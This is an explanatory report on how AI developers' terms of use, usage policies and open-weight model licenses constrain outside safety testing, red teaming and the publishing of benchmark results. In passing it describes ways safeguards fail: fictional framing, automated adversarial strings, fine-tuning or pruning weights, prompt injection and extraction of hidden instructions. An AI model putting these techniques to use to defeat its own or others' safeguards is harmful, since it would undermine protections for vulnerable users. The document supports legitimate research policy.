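# How License Terms and Usage Policies Limit Independent Safety Testing of AI Models

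## Who tests AI models from outside, and which contracts bind them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own AI models for dangerous or harmful behavior. University researchers, nonprofit groups, journalists, artists and government institutes also test these models from outside. Most of them work under a contract written by the company whose model they are testing. That contract usually forbids users to elicit harmful material from the model or get around its safeguards, and a company that spots a breach can close the tester's account or, in principle, go to court. Since at least 2024, researchers have been pressing the companies to change this.

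*Independent evaluation* is testing by people who neither work for the developer nor need its permission to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, asking whether evaluators can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, continue from one model release to the next, and attack a model without risking their own access. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, teams that designed their own tests but ran them on infrastructure controlled by others reached at most partial independence. The sample is small and was coded from documents, but one criterion applies beyond these projects: an evaluator controls a resource only if the provider can't withdraw it at will, so an ordinary account with an AI company doesn't qualify.

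Much outside testing is *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its flaws. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is authorized to imitate an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI researchers use the term more loosely, for testing with or without the company's consent. Much of the legal trouble arises because testers lack that consent.

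Outside testing is useful even when developers test their own models, because developers have a conflict of interest and outsiders find real problems. At an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a report by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise values outside evaluators for their lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. By early 2024, outsiders had exposed weaknesses in how models handle less widely used languages. They had also shown that customers could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) through the company's own interface. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a 2026 CyberScoop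 news story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models to government researchers, who found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Those researchers had the companies' cooperation, which most outsiders don't have.

### An account, an invitation or a download

Most outside researchers reach a model through an ordinary account. The model is *hosted*, meaning it runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the researcher sends it prompts through a chat page or through an API, an interface that lets a program send them. The researcher accepts the same contract as any other user, without negotiating it, and gets no extra permission to attack the model. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the safe-harbor paper's authors wrote that only a relatively small group of researchers, picked by the companies, had legal authorization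 to evaluate the risks of deployed models.

*Invited evaluators* are outsiders whom the developer selects and gives access under a separate agreement. OpenAI runs a red-teaming network for which it vets applicants, commissions tests and assigns the work. According to CyberScoop, some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also works with government AI safety institutes and other specialists. Invited evaluators can get access that ordinary account holders lack, such as the chance to test a model before release. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes external evaluators as typically short of model access, technical information and time. Companies have some reason for caution, since supporting outsiders takes staff time and those with deep access could leak trade secrets, though the paper describes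 leaks as unlikely. The more basic problem is that the company chooses who tests its models.

Researchers can test an *open-weight model* without an account or an invitation. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer therefore has no account to suspend, which Longpre and colleagues gave as the reason Meta's downloadable Llama models were popular among red-teamers in 2024. A local copy also stays the same from week to week, and researchers can see internal quantities that a chat page hides, such as the score the model gives each possible next word.

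A result on Llama, however, doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT. A commercial chatbot is a model wrapped in other software, including filters that may block prompts or answers. When it refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell which part of the system refused. Anyone who wants to know how the product behaves for its users has to test the product itself, which means opening an account and accepting its terms.

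### The documents behind a single test

The *terms of service* are the contract a user accepts to open an account. A person agrees to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service and to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) by accessing it, with no signature needed. Both contracts cover the chat products for individuals. A researcher who wants to send ten thousand prompts by script will normally need the API, which falls under Anthropic's commercial terms or OpenAI's Services Agreement instead. The May 2025 version of the Services Agreement (since updated) binds a customer who clicks "I agree", accepts an order form or starts using the service. The same prompt to the same model can therefore fall under different contracts, depending on whether the researcher sends it through the chat product or the API.

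The *usage policy*, also called an acceptable-use policy, lists permitted and forbidden uses. The terms of service make it binding. OpenAI requires users to comply with its policies, and Anthropic makes its policy part of the contract. A researcher who sends a forbidden prompt therefore breaches the contract, regardless of intent.

Companies also publish extra terms for particular products, which usually override the main agreement if the two conflict. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do this, as do Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* for the services they cover. OpenAI's Services Agreement ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, the agreement itself, and finally the policies.

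A line in the order form permitting adversarial tests would override the usage policy, but this helps only customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate one. For everyone else, the order form is a web page, and OpenAI declares void any terms that a customer, such as a university, adds through its own purchase order. The ranking also applies only when the documents conflict, so if the usage policy forbids something and the higher-ranked documents don't address it, the ban stands.

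The rules can also change during a study. OpenAI gives individual users at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially hurt them, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. A user who objects can stop using the service.

For an open-weight model, the main document is the *model license*, which sets the conditions for downloading and using the weights. A researcher who runs the model at home may have no other contract with the developer and so face no threat of suspension, but the license's conditions still apply. Meta's Llama 2 license, for example, ends a user's rights if the user brings the model's outputs into intellectual-property litigation. Licenses and terms of service can also overlap when a company supplies software for customers to install on their own machines. Under OpenAI's terms, an open-source license on a component overrides some of the main contract, for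 that component only, where it gives the customer more rights. Anthropic similarly lets open-source terms prevail for the parts of its software that carry them.

Buying access through an intermediary adds a contract, and the developer's rules still apply. For example, terms that Anthropic supplies through the reseller Carahsoft require the customer to follow Anthropic's usage policy. A cloud company that hosts models will also have terms for its own accounts. A clause that ranks the documents within one agreement, in case they conflict, doesn't normally govern a separate agreement with another company. A careful tester would assume that both sets of rules apply and that breaking either could end the access.

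An invited evaluator negotiates and signs a separate *evaluation agreement*. Whether it prevails over the standard terms depends on the drafting. Under one clause, OpenAI's Terms of Use replace any earlier or simultaneous agreement with the user about the services, apart from service-specific terms. Someone who signs an evaluation agreement and then opens a ChatGPT account could therefore face the argument that the second contract replaced the first. The obvious precaution is a sentence in the evaluation agreement giving it priority over standard terms, including any the evaluator accepts later. In its consumer terms, Anthropic allows a separate agreement to override one point, its right to suspend access without notice.

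Finally, a company may offer a *safe harbor*. A legal safe harbor is a promise or a law that shields good-faith research from legal claims if the researcher meets stated conditions. A technical safe harbor is a commitment not to suspend or block the accounts of good-faith researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for covering both, with conditions attached. Without a technical safe harbor, a company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account. HackerOne (2026), which runs programs for companies that invite reports of flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, but only for AI systems it owns or controls. A shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model could therefore allow tests of the chatbot but could not waive the model developer's terms.

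### Why a hosted model gives its owner more control

Longpre and colleagues point out that prominent AI models require an account and that their outputs aren't publicly visible. Outsiders therefore can't easily study a hosted model the way they can study a search engine, by typing queries without logging in, or a public social network, by reading what strangers post.

A company can identify who is testing its model through the researcher's account. OpenAI requires accurate registration details, forbids account sharing, and reserves the right to use prompts and answers to enforce its terms. The company can examine the whole test, but the researcher sees only what their own account shows.

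The privacy of outputs matters just as much. Researchers can study hate speech on a social network by collecting posts that other people wrote, but they can't collect other people's chatbot conversations. To study hate speech from a chatbot, they have to ask for it themselves, under their own names and against the usage policy. Some social networks have suspended researchers' accounts and sent legal threats, but they never had this much control over what outsiders could see.

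### Good faith, when the flaw is what the model writes

Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, and the usual answer depends on whether they act in good faith. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main US anti-hacking law. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to improve safety for the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or for the people who use them. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner is acting in bad faith, even if they call it research.

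A tester might use their own account to get poison-making instructions from a chatbot by putting the request in a fictional story. The tester would not have broken into anything or seen anyone else's data. The flaw would be in what the model wrote, and it is unclear whether that counts as a "security flaw or vulnerability." Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language gives security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

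Longpre and colleagues extend the definition of *good-faith research* to include research that solicits any unwanted behavior a company's usage policy normally disallows. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance instead has separate statements for traditional security research and for AI research, which covers such things as unintended outputs and safety bypasses. Under both approaches, good-faith research on AI means testing done to find and fix flaws, including harmful output, in a way designed to avoid harm.

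Avoiding harm is also harder when testing AI models. A security researcher can often prove that a vulnerability exists without taking the data it exposes, but a tester looking for harmful output usually has to produce some. A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect the tester from prosecution, and Longpre and colleagues warn that in certain jurisdictions generating certain content is illegal even for red teaming, particularly with image and video models.

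It's also less clear who should be told about the flaw. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who has extracted personal information in training data from AI models, told the 2024 workshop that AI testing lacks the settled rules software testing has for this. A flaw in a model available through an API affects both the developer and every company that has built a product on the model.

### One rule for misuse and for the test

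OpenAI forbids its users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic has a similar ban. These rules are sensible for a company that doesn't want its model to help someone poison people, but testing whether the safeguards work requires trying to get past them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief that shares six authors with the safe-harbor paper, says that company policies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (to talk them out of their safeguards), even to assess threats to US national security.

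Writing an exception for researchers is hard because researchers and malicious users may send exactly the same prompt. They differ in what they do with the answer, which the company can't see when the prompt arrives. If claiming to be a researcher were enough, malicious users would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling the two apart is the main challenge in protecting researchers' accounts. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that someone independent could review suspensions afterwards.

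Until something like that exists, the ban will deter researchers more than people who already mean to do harm, who have little reason to worry about breach of contract. A researcher has much more to lose from trying the attack and reporting that it worked, because they have a reputation, an employer and usually other projects that depend on the same account.

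## What usage policies and model licenses forbid

A fairly ordinary safety study may breach some company's rules at almost every step. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot gives self-harm advice to teenagers. Using real teenagers would be unethical, so adult researchers pose as them. They open test accounts, send ten thousand prompts by script and try to get past the chatbot's refusals. Then they train a grader, a small model that sorts the answers into safe and dangerous ones, and publish the results.

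The newest rules are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12. The underlying consumer terms of service are older, dating from January 2026 for OpenAI and October 2025 for Anthropic.

OpenAI's usage policies may forbid the study outright. They prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the phrase. The natural reading is that nobody may test the safety of OpenAI's models unless OpenAI asks them to, so the team would be in breach whatever prompts it used. A narrower reading is that nobody may use ChatGPT to probe someone else's systems uninvited. The surrounding items don't make clear which reading is right, since they range from gambling to "circumventing our safeguards". Longpre and colleagues concluded in 2024 that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation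 of most sensitive flaws, and on the natural reading OpenAI now comes close to admitting this. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list the phrase among its changes, so the phrase is probably older than the current version.

The same policy allows the use of OpenAI's models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking". The team could argue that its study is model evaluation, but this permission appears in a passage about training other models and applies "within these boundaries", so it doesn't obviously lift a ban made elsewhere. It would be safer to ask OpenAI for an exception, which it may grant to "specific partners" case by case after looking at the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The one example it gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, which does little to support a request from a psychology department.

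### Opening the test accounts

OpenAI requires accurate and complete registration details and accepts users as young as 13 with a parent or guardian's permission. To test how ChatGPT treats an account registered to a fifteen-year-old, an adult researcher would have to enter a false date of birth, which clearly breaches the terms. Registering truthfully and typing "I'm fifteen" in the chat avoids that breach, but it doesn't test any protections that depend on the registered age.

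Anthropic sets the minimum age for its consumer products at 18, so the second method is the only sensible one for Claude. The researcher imitates a teenager who lied at sign-up or borrowed a parent's account. Pretending to be a teenager inside the conversation is probably fine in itself. Anthropic forbids using its services "to deceive any person", but a chatbot isn't a person in the ordinary sense, and the researcher deceives nobody else.

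The team may also want several accounts, so that one conversation can't influence the next through the chatbot's memory of its user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using multiple accounts only to avoid detection, get around guardrails, or send "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate" the policy. Sending the same question from ten accounts therefore looks permissible as long as the policy allows the question itself.

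OpenAI forbids sharing a ChatGPT account, so each researcher needs their own. It also forbids circumventing rate limits, so a research team can't spread its prompts across its members' accounts to get past a cap on messages.

Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning through another account, and forbids anyone from giving access to "a person or entity that was previously banned". If Anthropic bans the lead researcher, a colleague who runs the remaining prompts for them may be in breach too. It's unclear whether a whole laboratory or university could count as the banned entity.

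Companies have a good reason for these rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest user could reach. The university team's ten thousand prompts would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total, but the clause applies to any number of prompts.

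Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. In response, the company gathered its rules on deception into one section, which also forbids planting content of disguised origin in the sources that AI systems use to answer questions. A researcher who has Claude write fake web pages to test whether a chatbot with web search will rely on them could breach this rule even if the pages deceive no human reader.

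### Sending the prompts

Consumer terms also restrict automated testing. OpenAI forbids users of its consumer products to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic bars access to its consumer services "through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) banned data extraction "other than as permitted through the APIs", and its *Services Agreement* has a similar clause. Researchers could run scripted tests through the API, but it may lack the filters, memory and age protections of the app that teenagers use. To test the app without a script, they would have to type each prompt by hand. At two minutes a prompt, ten thousand prompts would take one person more than eight working weeks.

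Anti-scraping rules protect a company's servers and its commercial position. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI companies trained their models on content scraped from other people and now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

Whether the prompts themselves break the rules depends on each company's wording. OpenAI forbids the use of its services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation". A researcher who asks for self-harm advice only to read and record it has arguably not promoted or facilitated self-harm. Anthropic also uses the words "promote" and "facilitate", but its examples include "soliciting methods" and asking for instructions on hiding self-harm from others. If a simulated teenager asks how to hide a self-harm injury from her parents, the question alone fits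 that description. The purpose of the question might still matter, because the examples are meant to illustrate promoting or facilitating self-harm, but this argument is weak, and a researcher who relies on it risks losing their account.

OpenAI also prohibits "exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm". The study involves no minors, so it shouldn't breach this rule, but to OpenAI a convincing imitation of a teenager in distress looks like a real one.

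Whether a chatbot answers a request is a poor guide to whether the developer's terms permit it. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where the terms ruled out professional advice. Anthropic also tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

Bans on harmful output are the easiest of these rules to defend, because filters miss a lot and cannot catch some misuse at all. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email, a message meant to trick someone into giving up a password. It can be word for word identical to an innocent one. A contract at least gives the company grounds to act once it learns what the user was doing.

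Anthropic's newest conduct rule forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule targets extreme and deliberate abuse, not legitimate testing. The word "needless" also gives researchers some leeway. Sood adds that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by having Claude end the conversation. That could still spoil a study of how the model holds up under long hostile exchanges, because it would cut short the conversations of most interest.

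### Getting past a refusal

If the chatbot refuses, the team will want to test how firm the refusal is. OpenAI bans circumventing safeguards in its usage policies and its consumer terms. Anthropic's more detailed rule bars users from intentionally bypassing guardrails without its prior authorization, and it counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as one way of doing so. Anthropic gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

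The line between ordinary conversation and bypassing a safeguard is unclear. A teenager who gets a refusal may ask again, say that the request is for a story, or keep talking for an hour until the subject comes up again. A realistic test has to include these approaches, which take no technical skill, but the story excuse is a well-known jailbreak. On Anthropic's wording, even a blunt request could count as bypassing, since it "instructs" the model to produce something harmful. The word "intentionally" doesn't help researchers much, because they are trying to find out whether the safeguard fails, whereas a real teenager who has never heard of a safeguard has a better defense.

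Companies keep this rule as a legal backup because they can't yet make their safeguards reliable. Henderson and Lemley describe models whose safeguards failed under ordinary persuasion, and others whose safeguards failed against a string of odd characters found by automated search. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and in one experiment on ChatGPT this cost less than a dollar.

Most of the research exceptions attach to this clause, and they all depend on the company's consent:

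- Anthropic requires "prior authorization". It also runs programs that give approved users adjusted safeguards, but the two it names cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither obviously fits a study of self-harm advice.
- OpenAI has only its general power to make exceptions for partners.
- Google's policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. This is the closest of the four to a true research exception, but Google decides when it applies.
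- xAI, in its acceptable-use policy of January 2025, exempted people on an official red team or with the company's "official blessing".

Anthropic has a broader exception for security research, which needs no permission from Anthropic. Users may look for vulnerabilities in systems they own, in systems whose owner has agreed, or within an authorized program for reporting flaws. But the exception applies only to Anthropic's rules on breaking into computers and networks. Researchers may use Claude to test a hospital's website with the hospital's consent, but the separate ban on jailbreaking Claude still applies.

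### Finding out why it failed

If some of the answers are dangerous, the team will want to know whether a filter missed the prompt, the model failed to recognize the user's age, or the operator's hidden instructions made the answers worse. Investigating these causes may breach the ban on reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is built by studying it from outside.

OpenAI forbids attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including models, algorithms and systems. Anthropic's consumer terms are worded more narrowly. They prohibit reducing the services "to human-readable form", wording that comes from ordinary software licenses and doesn't fit neural networks well. Both companies make an exception where the law doesn't allow such a ban.

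Recording what a chatbot says is probably not reverse engineering, but sending carefully varied prompts to infer which filter is running, or to extract the hidden instructions, is much closer to discovering an "underlying component". OpenAI's November 2026 policy also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working a model produces before it answers, by reverse engineering or circumvention. The team would like to see this reasoning because it might show whether the chatbot had recognized that the user was fifteen.

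The main purpose of this clause is to stop copying. OpenAI's 2023 business terms list "model extraction or stealing attacks" in the same sentence as decompiling. Henderson and Lemley likewise describe rivals who reverse engineer a closed model by submitting prompts and recording the responses. Safety testers use the same method for a different purpose, but a clause that bans the method applies to both groups.

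### Training the grader

A small team can't closely read ten thousand answers, so the researchers label a few hundred by hand and train a model to label the rest. Training that model may fall under the *competing-model clause*, which restricts using a chatbot's outputs to build other AI models. Versions of the clause differ in which models they cover.

| Terms | What they restrict | A self-harm grader used only by the team |
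|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer terms, January 2026 | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Supplying training data, labels or scores for models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's models or services | Probably allowed, with some doubt |
| Anthropic, usage policy, November 2026 | Using outputs to train "an AI model" without authorization | Barred without authorization |
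| Anthropic, consumer terms, October 2025 | Developing competing products or services, "including to develop or train any" AI model | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Developing models that compete with the service | Probably allowed |
| DeepSeek, hosted service, January 2025 | No ban; the terms listed training other models among the permitted uses | Allowed |

Anthropic's usage policy is the strictest. Its rule covers any AI model, including a grader, although its examples, "model scraping" and "model distillation", suggest that the company is worried about copies of Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. The version in Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, mentions only "competing AI models". The team is still bound by the broader rule, because the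 usage policy applies to API customers too.

It is unclear what OpenAI would count as a substitute. A grader that sorts text into safe and dangerous doesn't compete with ChatGPT, because it can't hold a conversation, but a good self-harm grader does some of the same work as the moderation tools OpenAI gives developers. OpenAI's 2023 business terms allowed customers to train models that "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they didn't distribute them or offer them commercially. The current Services Agreement has a "Permitted Exception" to the competing-model clause, and the November usage policies preserve it. If the exception still has its 2023 meaning, it covers the grader as long as the team keeps it private. The team would lose that protection by publishing the grader, which researchers normally do with such tools so that others can check their work.

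OpenAI justifies its clause on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". This is a real concern for general-purpose models, as the distillation campaign that Anthropic described suggests, but it has little bearing on a grader that would inherit no dangerous capabilities. Henderson and Lemley attribute these clauses to a desire to keep competitors away. Both explanations can be true, but neither gives a company much reason to object to the university's grader.

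### Publishing

Some vendors use a separate type of clause to ban the publication of test results outright. Even without one, several of the terms above affect what the team can include in its paper.

The first difficulty is releasing the data. OpenAI's November 2026 policy covers people who "supply" training material for substitute models, even if they don't train the model themselves. It also applies when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for that purpose. If the team posts its labeled conversations online, any AI company can download and train on them. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether posting a dataset publicly counts as supplying it to a competitor that downloads it. The team could release the data only to people who promise not to train on it, but this would make the data less open.

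The methods section carries a smaller risk. OpenAI forbids users to "assist anyone" in reverse engineering its services, so describing a method for extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions could breach its terms even if readers have to carry it out themselves.

A broader clause in Anthropic's consumer terms forbids using the services to engage in conduct that Anthropic "reasonably believe[s]" exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A paper showing that Claude gives dangerous advice to teenagers would harm Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic might have trouble arguing that writing the paper counts as using Claude, and its belief would have to be reasonable. Still, a cautious university lawyer could see the clause as a reason to hold the paper back, whatever Anthropic intended.

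The terms also cover who owns the quoted answers. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user. Anthropic does so "subject to your compliance with our Terms", so a team that broke the rules to get an answer may not receive those rights. This may matter little in practice, since Henderson and Lemley doubt that the companies have any rights in the outputs.

### Running a downloaded model instead

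The team could avoid many of these problems by testing an open-weight model on the university's own computers. It would have no account that a provider could close, would not need false birth dates, and could send a million prompts overnight without hitting a rate limit. Account rules would apply again only if the team rented the model from a hosting company.

Many open-weight licenses contain *use restrictions*, also called behavioral-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of the model wherever it runs. The developer can't watch for breaches, so it will usually learn of one only when somebody makes it public. Researchers whose tests breach a license reveal this when they publish, while people who misuse a model in private have no reason to disclose it.

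The best-known family of such licenses is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, interviewed four developers who had chosen one. The developers said they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. Standard open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache place no limits on use, so with only those licenses, the developers could either release their work without such limits or not release it. One of them said drafting a license was "not our expertise", which helps explain why so many projects copied each other's clauses.

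Developers of open-weight models also have few other ways to prevent misuse. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. According to Henderson and Lemley, pruning three percent of a model's weights can remove its safety guardrails. McDuff and colleagues thought use restrictions could deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because companies employ lawyers to make sure they comply. That seems right for companies, but much less plausible for an anonymous person generating fake nude images. It's also uncertain whether a court would enforce such a license at all.

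The clauses overlap heavily, but small differences in wording matter to testers. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares three harassment clauses. The license of BigScience, the research project behind the BLOOM language model, forbids use of the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". A researcher who makes the model write an insult but shows it to nobody has not harassed anyone. Meta's policy for Llama 2 and 3 forbids users to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, which also seems to require more than a private test. Google's policy for Gemma, its open-weight family, prohibits "generation of content that may harm or promote the harm of individuals". Red teams generate such content as part of their work, so the self-harm study would fit Google's description even if it were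 run on a laptop with no internet connection.

Some licenses treat self-harm separately. McDuff and colleagues run an online tool that assembles RAIL licenses from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. One optional clause forbids use in connection with activities that risk death or bodily harm, including self-harm, and only 14 percent of the 308 licenses made with the tool included it. A compulsory clause bans unaccredited medical advice but exempts "an internal research context with independent and accountable oversight". A university study with ethics approval could plausibly meet that condition, but the exemption covers only medical advice.

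Meta has tightened its Llama terms on bypassing safeguards but loosened them on training other models. Since Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, its acceptable-use policy has also forbidden users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures. A jailbreak test on a local copy can therefore breach the same kind of rule as a test on a hosted chatbot. The Llama 2 license barred the use of outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, provided that the name of any such model, if distributed, begins with "Llama". A team that trained its grader on Llama 3.1's answers could publish it under such a name.

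Llama 2's litigation clause has lasted longer, and Meta kept it in Llama 3 and Llama 4. It ends the license of anyone who sues Meta or another party claiming that the model or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. The Apache license has a milder version, which ends only patent rights and only for people who sue over patents. Meta presumably thinks that someone who sues over the model shouldn't keep using it for free. The clause doesn't affect the self-harm study, but it does affect a novelist or newspaper that runs Llama to see whether it reproduces their work. They can keep testing only until they sue over what they find.

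### How common use restrictions are

Both papers by McDuff and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The first covered more than 170,000 model listings, of which 41,700 used a RAIL license and 3,566 used the Llama 2 license as of January 2024. The share of listings with use restrictions rose from almost nothing to over 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022.

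The 2025 study covered about 1.7 million listings, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Use restrictions applied to 12.1 percent and open-source licenses to 61.5 percent. These must be percentages of the licensed listings, since they add up to 73.6 percent and only about 38 percent of all listings had a license. On that basis, roughly 79,000 listings had use restrictions. That is about three quarters more than in the first count, but the share fell by almost half because models under open-source licenses grew faster in number.

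Many listings are minor variants of one original, and a count of listings gives a model with a hundred downloads the same weight as one with a hundred million. A tester benefits more from knowing which major families carry restrictions. In 2025 the restricted families included Llama, Gemma, Falcon and versions 2 and 3 of DeepSeek's models. Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen came under open-source licenses with no such clauses. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license in January 2025, so one developer's terms can differ between releases. The university team could run its whole study on Qwen, including the jailbreaks and the published grader, without breaching a use restriction.

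## Clauses against publishing benchmark results

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that testers run on different products to compare them. Some software contracts contain a *benchmark-publication ban*, which forbids users to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Programmers often call it a *DeWitt clause*, after David DeWitt, the database researcher whose tests reportedly provoked it. The self-harm study described above would produce a benchmark result, the percentage of dangerous answers each chatbot gave. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms don't contain such a ban, but it does appear elsewhere in the AI industry, mostly in terms for cloud services, chip software and unreleased products.

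### What happened at Wisconsin

In 1981 DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin were finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that no standard database benchmark existed, so they wrote one. DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill then ran it on several databases and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow, according to *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002).

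That much is well documented, but the account of Oracle's reaction rests mainly on DeWitt's memory. Twenty years later he told Dyck that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, had phoned DeWitt's department chair and said "You have to fire this guy". The university did not fire him. DeWitt was presumably repeating what the chair had told him and was hardly neutral, but he was close to the events.

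Other parts of the story have weaker support. Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats the story that Ellison stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates, but introduces it with "it's also said". Olsson and Xin (2021) claim in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, a post for the data company Databricks, that Ellison personally ordered the clause, but they took this from Wikipedia. DeWitt himself was vaguer, telling Dyck that "everybody soon inserted this clause" and that IBM still hadn't.

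*The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) lists Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the big database vendors using the clause by that year. Researchers often got around it by not naming the systems they tested. Olsson and Xin note that papers compare anonymous systems labeled "DBMS-X", and that many comparisons are never published. Anonymous results let a scientist publish a method but don't help anyone choose a database. They would be even less useful in safety research, since a parent can't act on a finding that an unnamed model gives teenagers self-harm advice.

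### From a ban to a right to test back

Vendors have a legitimate complaint about unfair tests. A database's speed depends on its settings, and a rival can tune its own product carefully while leaving the other on its defaults. Results also vary with the workload, the amount of data and the server region, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post for the database company PlanetScale. Vendors also argue that reviewers who must ask permission will test the latest version, as FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) explains. AI tests have the same weaknesses. A chatbot's answers can change with its hidden instructions or the model version, so a careless test can make a fairly safe product look dangerous.

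The strictest clauses go much further than this complaint justifies. Snowflake (2018), a cloud data company, forbade customers to use its products "in order to benchmark" them, so even a private test was a breach. Other vendors allow testing but ban publishing the results, or require prior written consent to publish them. A vendor that requires consent can approve flattering results and refuse the rest, and readers won't know what it refused.

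Requiring testers to publish their full method deals with the complaint more directly. Snowflake (2021) later adopted a policy that let customers publish a test if they included "all information necessary to replicate" it. If a tester had chosen bad settings, Snowflake could rerun the test with better ones and publish the difference.

Cloud companies have added a reciprocal condition. An earlier version of the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required anyone who benchmarked its services to disclose the full method and let AWS test their products in return. AWS could then publish its results "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in the other party's terms. The condition is aimed at competitors, who might otherwise publish unflattering figures about AWS while their own terms barred AWS from publishing figures about them.

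Google Cloud used to require customers to get "Google's prior written consent" before publishing benchmark results, according to an older version of its terms quoted in a forum post titled *DeWitt Clause*. The company lists revisions to its benchmarking terms in November 2022, August 2023 and December 2025. The current terms let customers publish results if they disclose the full method and allow Google to test their publicly available products. The second condition has little effect on a university with no products on the market, but a startup that sells its own safety filter would have to let Google test the filter and publish the results.

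Google's clause also restricts who may run benchmarks, which may matter more to safety testers. A customer may run them "itself (but may not permit a third party to)", so a hospital using a Google model through Google Cloud couldn't have an outside auditor benchmark the model through the hospital's account. The auditor would need its own account, and might then test a different setup from the one the patients use.

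### New York against Network Associates

The best-known court case on these clauses concerned Network Associates, which sold McAfee anti-virus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. Its disks and download page carried a notice that customers "shall not disclose the result of any benchmark test" without written approval. The notice also banned publishing reviews without consent.

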